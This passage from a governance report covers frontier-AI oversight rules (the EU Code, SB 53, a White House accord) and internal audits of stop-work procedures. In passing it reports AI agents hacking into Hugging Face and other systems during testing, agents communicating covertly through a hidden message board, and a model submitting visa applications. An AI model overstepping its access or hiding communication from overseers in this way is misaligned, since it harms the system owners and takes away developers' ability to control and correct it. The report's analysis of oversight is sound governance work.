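Its best argument is that the joint head owns the risks, as the Code expects of a head of research, and can hardly reduce them without safety staff. If a chief risk officer monitors them, nobody holds two incompatible jobs. This is persuasive as long as the chief risk officer has people who can do the work. Monitoring includes conducting risk assessments, and if everyone able to test a model works for the joint head, the chief risk officer can only read what the joint head's staff have written.

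The restriction covers members of the "management body", which sets the company's strategy and runs it from day to day. The developer might also argue that its vice president is exempt because she does not belong to this body, but one of the Code's examples of an executive responsible for monitoring is a vice president. If the developer assigns the monitoring to her boss instead, and he is responsible for research, he has the same conflict.

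A third defence is that an advisory group and a board committee together provide enough checking. The Code allows for this argument, but the developer would have to persuade the regulator without relying on the presumption.

Critics of the arrangement can point to the Code's rule, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that companies must interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. If the restriction exists to stop the person responsible for progress on a model from also judging its danger, then giving a colleague the title of chief risk officer without any staff would comply with the wording but not achieve that purpose.

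The critics have the better case if the joint head is the only executive who monitors risk. But if a second executive can order an evaluation and has staff to run it, the developer's case is stronger, and merging research and safety is probably compatible with the Code. The EU's AI Office can check which is true, because each signatory must describe in its safety framework how it allocates responsibility, and give the office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. The public may see only a summary. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has a section defining these responsibilities, which a developer could use as a starting point.

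### Signatories and enforcement

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff published by METR, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to the Code. Meta declined to sign. The AI Act still applies to Meta, which must demonstrate compliance by other means and may face more requests for information. The part of the Act behind this section of the Code requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not mention executives' jobs, so the Code's restriction is at most a benchmark for Meta.

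The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission can request information, demand access to models and have models recalled. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever was higher.

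By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could begin that month. These reports concern the break-ins during testing and do not mention who manages safety staff.

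Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts this kind of testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The exemption might cover OpenAI's unreleased research model, which was behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. It would be harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part. Under the Code, signatories should manage risk throughout a model's life, including development before release.

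### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using at least 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, protect model weights and respond to incidents, and the internal governance practices that make sure this happens. The law does not prescribe a reporting line for this work.

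The law does hold developers to their promises. Kodama and Chen explain that a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. If its framework gave the head of safety the power to halt any training run, a chief executive who overruled that decision would put the company in breach of the law. Each fine is small for such companies, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, though a public finding might hurt more. But the law also gives developers a reason to promise less or to describe their governance vaguely.

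SB 53 also requires large developers to let employees who assess or manage risk send warnings anonymously. A warning qualifies if the employee believes in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company has broken this law. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. This is the most useful part, because it would show an employee that a warning had stalled. The law also prohibits retaliation against these employees for taking qualifying concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or colleagues with authority to investigate.

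This channel might not have caught the observation at OpenAI in late May 2026, which did not look like a sign of catastrophe. A company needs an ordinary procedure with a much lower threshold for warnings like that.

### Who classifies an incident

Developers now have several deadlines for reporting incidents to governments:

| Rule | Type of incident | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
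| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, while the EU's runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. In the EU, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. Under both sets of rules, someone has to classify the incident before the developer can tell which deadline applies, if any.

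OpenAI's outage of 5 July shows how much can depend on an incident's classification. If responders had classified the takeover of Artifactory as a serious breach involving OpenAI's models, the EU Code would have called for a report by 10 July, the day before agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The report itself would not have stopped them, but whoever wrote it would have needed to ask about the message board that responders had found on 27 June, because a first report has to set out the chain of events and the model's part in it. If the responders treated the outage as an ordinary break-in, or thought it was not serious enough, no report was due.

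The break-in at Hugging Face is also difficult to classify under SB 53. The critical safety incidents defined in the law mostly involve death, injury or catastrophe, but they also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. A security responder might conclude that the law did not apply because the intrusion injured nobody, while a safety researcher might regard the agents' hidden communication as deception. The law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, but that exclusion might not apply because ExploitGym was a test of hacking.

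A company therefore needs to decide in advance who classifies incidents. On-call responders are quick, but they are trained to think of human attackers. Lawyers know the definitions, but may prefer a narrow reading, like the general counsel in the hospital example. The research executive's staff understand the test best. But the Code already makes the executives who own the risks responsible for managing the response to serious incidents. If they also control the classification, the people whose work caused an incident can decide that it does not count.

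A reasonable solution is for the responder on duty to make a provisional classification within hours, which would start the reporting deadline. Safety and security staff could each raise the classification, but lowering it would need written approval from the executive who monitors risk. This follows the Columbia investigators' advice on who should classify anomalies. It would produce some unnecessary reports. The Code slightly reduces the harm these could do to the company by stating that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although this may not reassure a company facing lawsuits very much.

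### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

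A government task force soon told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It did so after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the task force agreed on a schedule. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the commitments:

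- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unintended ways, as happened at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. But the commitments do not define the "critical areas" the controls should cover, set a date for finishing an audit, or include a penalty for missing a deadline, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

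The published accounts of the accord and of the December schedule do not specify whom the internal team reports to, so all three invented companies could satisfy the December commitment, including the one whose safety staff work for the head of research. The accounts also do not specify who hires the external auditor or who receives the results. If the head of research does both, the auditor may be little more independent than an employee.

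The board committee is the only part of the schedule that directly concerns where these functions sit. The committee would be more useful if the internal team's leader and the auditor could both speak to it without executives present. The companies could arrange this themselves before the January meeting.

### Proposals for internal audit

Unlike an external auditor, who only visits, an internal audit team stays at the developer and can follow up. Schuett (2024) argued that such a team could check for risks arising from how a developer is organised, which tests of models miss. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the team would do and describes three kinds of audit.

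A model-level audit checks whether tests for dangerous capabilities are valid and whether safeguards block harmful requests. It provides the most direct evidence about danger, but it needs rare specialists, can delay a release and soon goes out of date. A system-level audit covers the surrounding controls, such as monitoring, access to weights and incident response. A governance-level audit checks who can make decisions and whether warnings reach them. It is the cheapest of the three and stays valid the longest, but by itself it can approve a sound procedure that nobody follows. Gomez and colleagues give Equifax as an example.

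They prefer a mixture of internal and external staff. The chief audit executive, an employee, would run the programme and bring in outside specialists for particular audits. An entirely internal team knows the company well and can work with secret material, but outsiders may not trust it. An entirely external team looks more independent, but the developer must share more secrets with it, and the audit firm may want to sell the developer other services. A developer can change its approach over time. Monzo, a British bank, began with outside auditors in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

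Other industries usually audit their riskiest activities once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so a developer might release three between annual audits. They suggest keeping the annual cycle for governance and stable systems, and auditing more often after a serious incident. They also suggest continuous automated checks where possible, and rapid reviews of six to eight weeks for new problems. A rapid review gives the board an answer sooner but provides weaker assurance.

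The chief audit executive would report directly to the board, which would approve the audit plan. Auditors would also need access to information. Organisation charts, policies and procedures show what a company intends to do and how, but only interviews, incident records and technical logs can show whether staff do it.

### Auditing a stop-work procedure

For example, a developer might adopt a rule like OpenAI's, which gives staff 30 minutes to dismiss a serious alert or pause the run. The board's risk committee might then include this procedure in the year's audit plan.

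The auditors start with the written policy, the on-call rota and the list of accounts that can stop a run. They find that two of the nine duty officers have no permission to stop anything on the company's newest computers.

Next they look at records. Staff received 40 serious alerts in the last three months. They dismissed 31 within the time limit, paused the run in response to six, and let the run continue past 30 minutes without a decision in the other three cases. An outside specialist rereads the transcripts behind the 31 dismissals and thinks four were unjustified. In all four cases, the researcher whose experiment was running made the final decision.

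Then the auditors run a live test. Only the committee's chair and one security engineer know about it. At 2:06 on a Saturday morning, the engineer adds a fake transcript to a harmless evaluation. In the transcript, two agents plan to use a stolen password. The monitor pages the duty officer immediately. She phones the research lead, who asks for time to look. The 30 minutes run out at 2:36 while they are still discussing it. At 2:50 she decides to stop the run, but she is one of the two officers who don't have permission to do so. A colleague stops it at 3:08, 62 minutes after the alert. At 9 a.m. a researcher restarts it without asking anyone, and the software allows it.

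The auditors show their draft to the managers involved, who may correct facts and add a reply but may not remove a finding. The report recommends giving every duty officer permission to stop runs, naming a safety lead to settle disagreements that last 30 minutes, and making the software require a second approval for restarts. The head of research replies that the time limit should be an hour, and the report includes this objection.

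The chief audit executive presents two pages to the risk committee, first with executives in the room and then without them. The directors keep the 30-minute limit. They also ban hacking tests with reduced safeguards outside office hours until the procedure passes a second test. The chief audit executive repeats the test six weeks later without warning and tells the committee the result.

### Friction, capture and scarce expertise

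Schuett accepts that audits create friction, as do Gomez and colleagues. Interviews and document requests fall on safety and security staff who must also write reports for regulators and help outside reviewers, and Schuett warns of "assurance fatigue". The burden depends heavily on what the auditors examine. The hypothetical audit interrupted one harmless evaluation, took some hours of staff time and delayed no release. Developers could begin with audits like this one and use the same records for several reviewers. Model-level audits would still be disruptive, and a company should probably save them for its most dangerous models.

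Capture by management is harder to prevent. Reporting to the board protects auditors from executives only if the board is willing to challenge those executives. That is less certain at a company where founders have special voting rights or most directors sit on both of its boards. Independent auditors can also be right and still have no effect, as happened at Equifax before its breach, so the second test in the invented audit is as important as the first. A board could also promise to record its reasons whenever it rejects a finding, so that regulators can read them.

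Outside reviewers help with capture, but they have interests too. Gomez and colleagues list Irregular, the contractor in Anthropic's and Meta's incidents, among the outside companies that already assess AI models. Auditors should not check tests that their own company supplied.

The objection about expertise is strongest for model-level audits, since few people can judge whether a test of a model's capabilities is valid, and most of them work for the developers. A company could recruit auditors from its own safety teams, but they might then check controls they had designed, and the safety teams would lose good people. Gomez and colleagues mention a waiting period before former safety staff audit their old work. System-level and governance-level audits can draw on ordinary security and audit skills, which could have been enough to find that two duty officers lacked permission to stop a run.

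Outside specialists can do some of the remaining work without full access. Using only documents, METR assessed OpenAI's method for testing whether people could retrain an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to be dangerous. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had limited and temporary access to the written reasoning of two OpenAI models. Such arrangements protect secrets, but auditors should give the board weaker assurances when they have had less access.

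Six large companies have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the same month, so specialists will be scarce and some of the first audits may be superficial. A board would learn more from a small audit that checks whether staff can stop a run on a Saturday night than from a broad one that only reviews policies.
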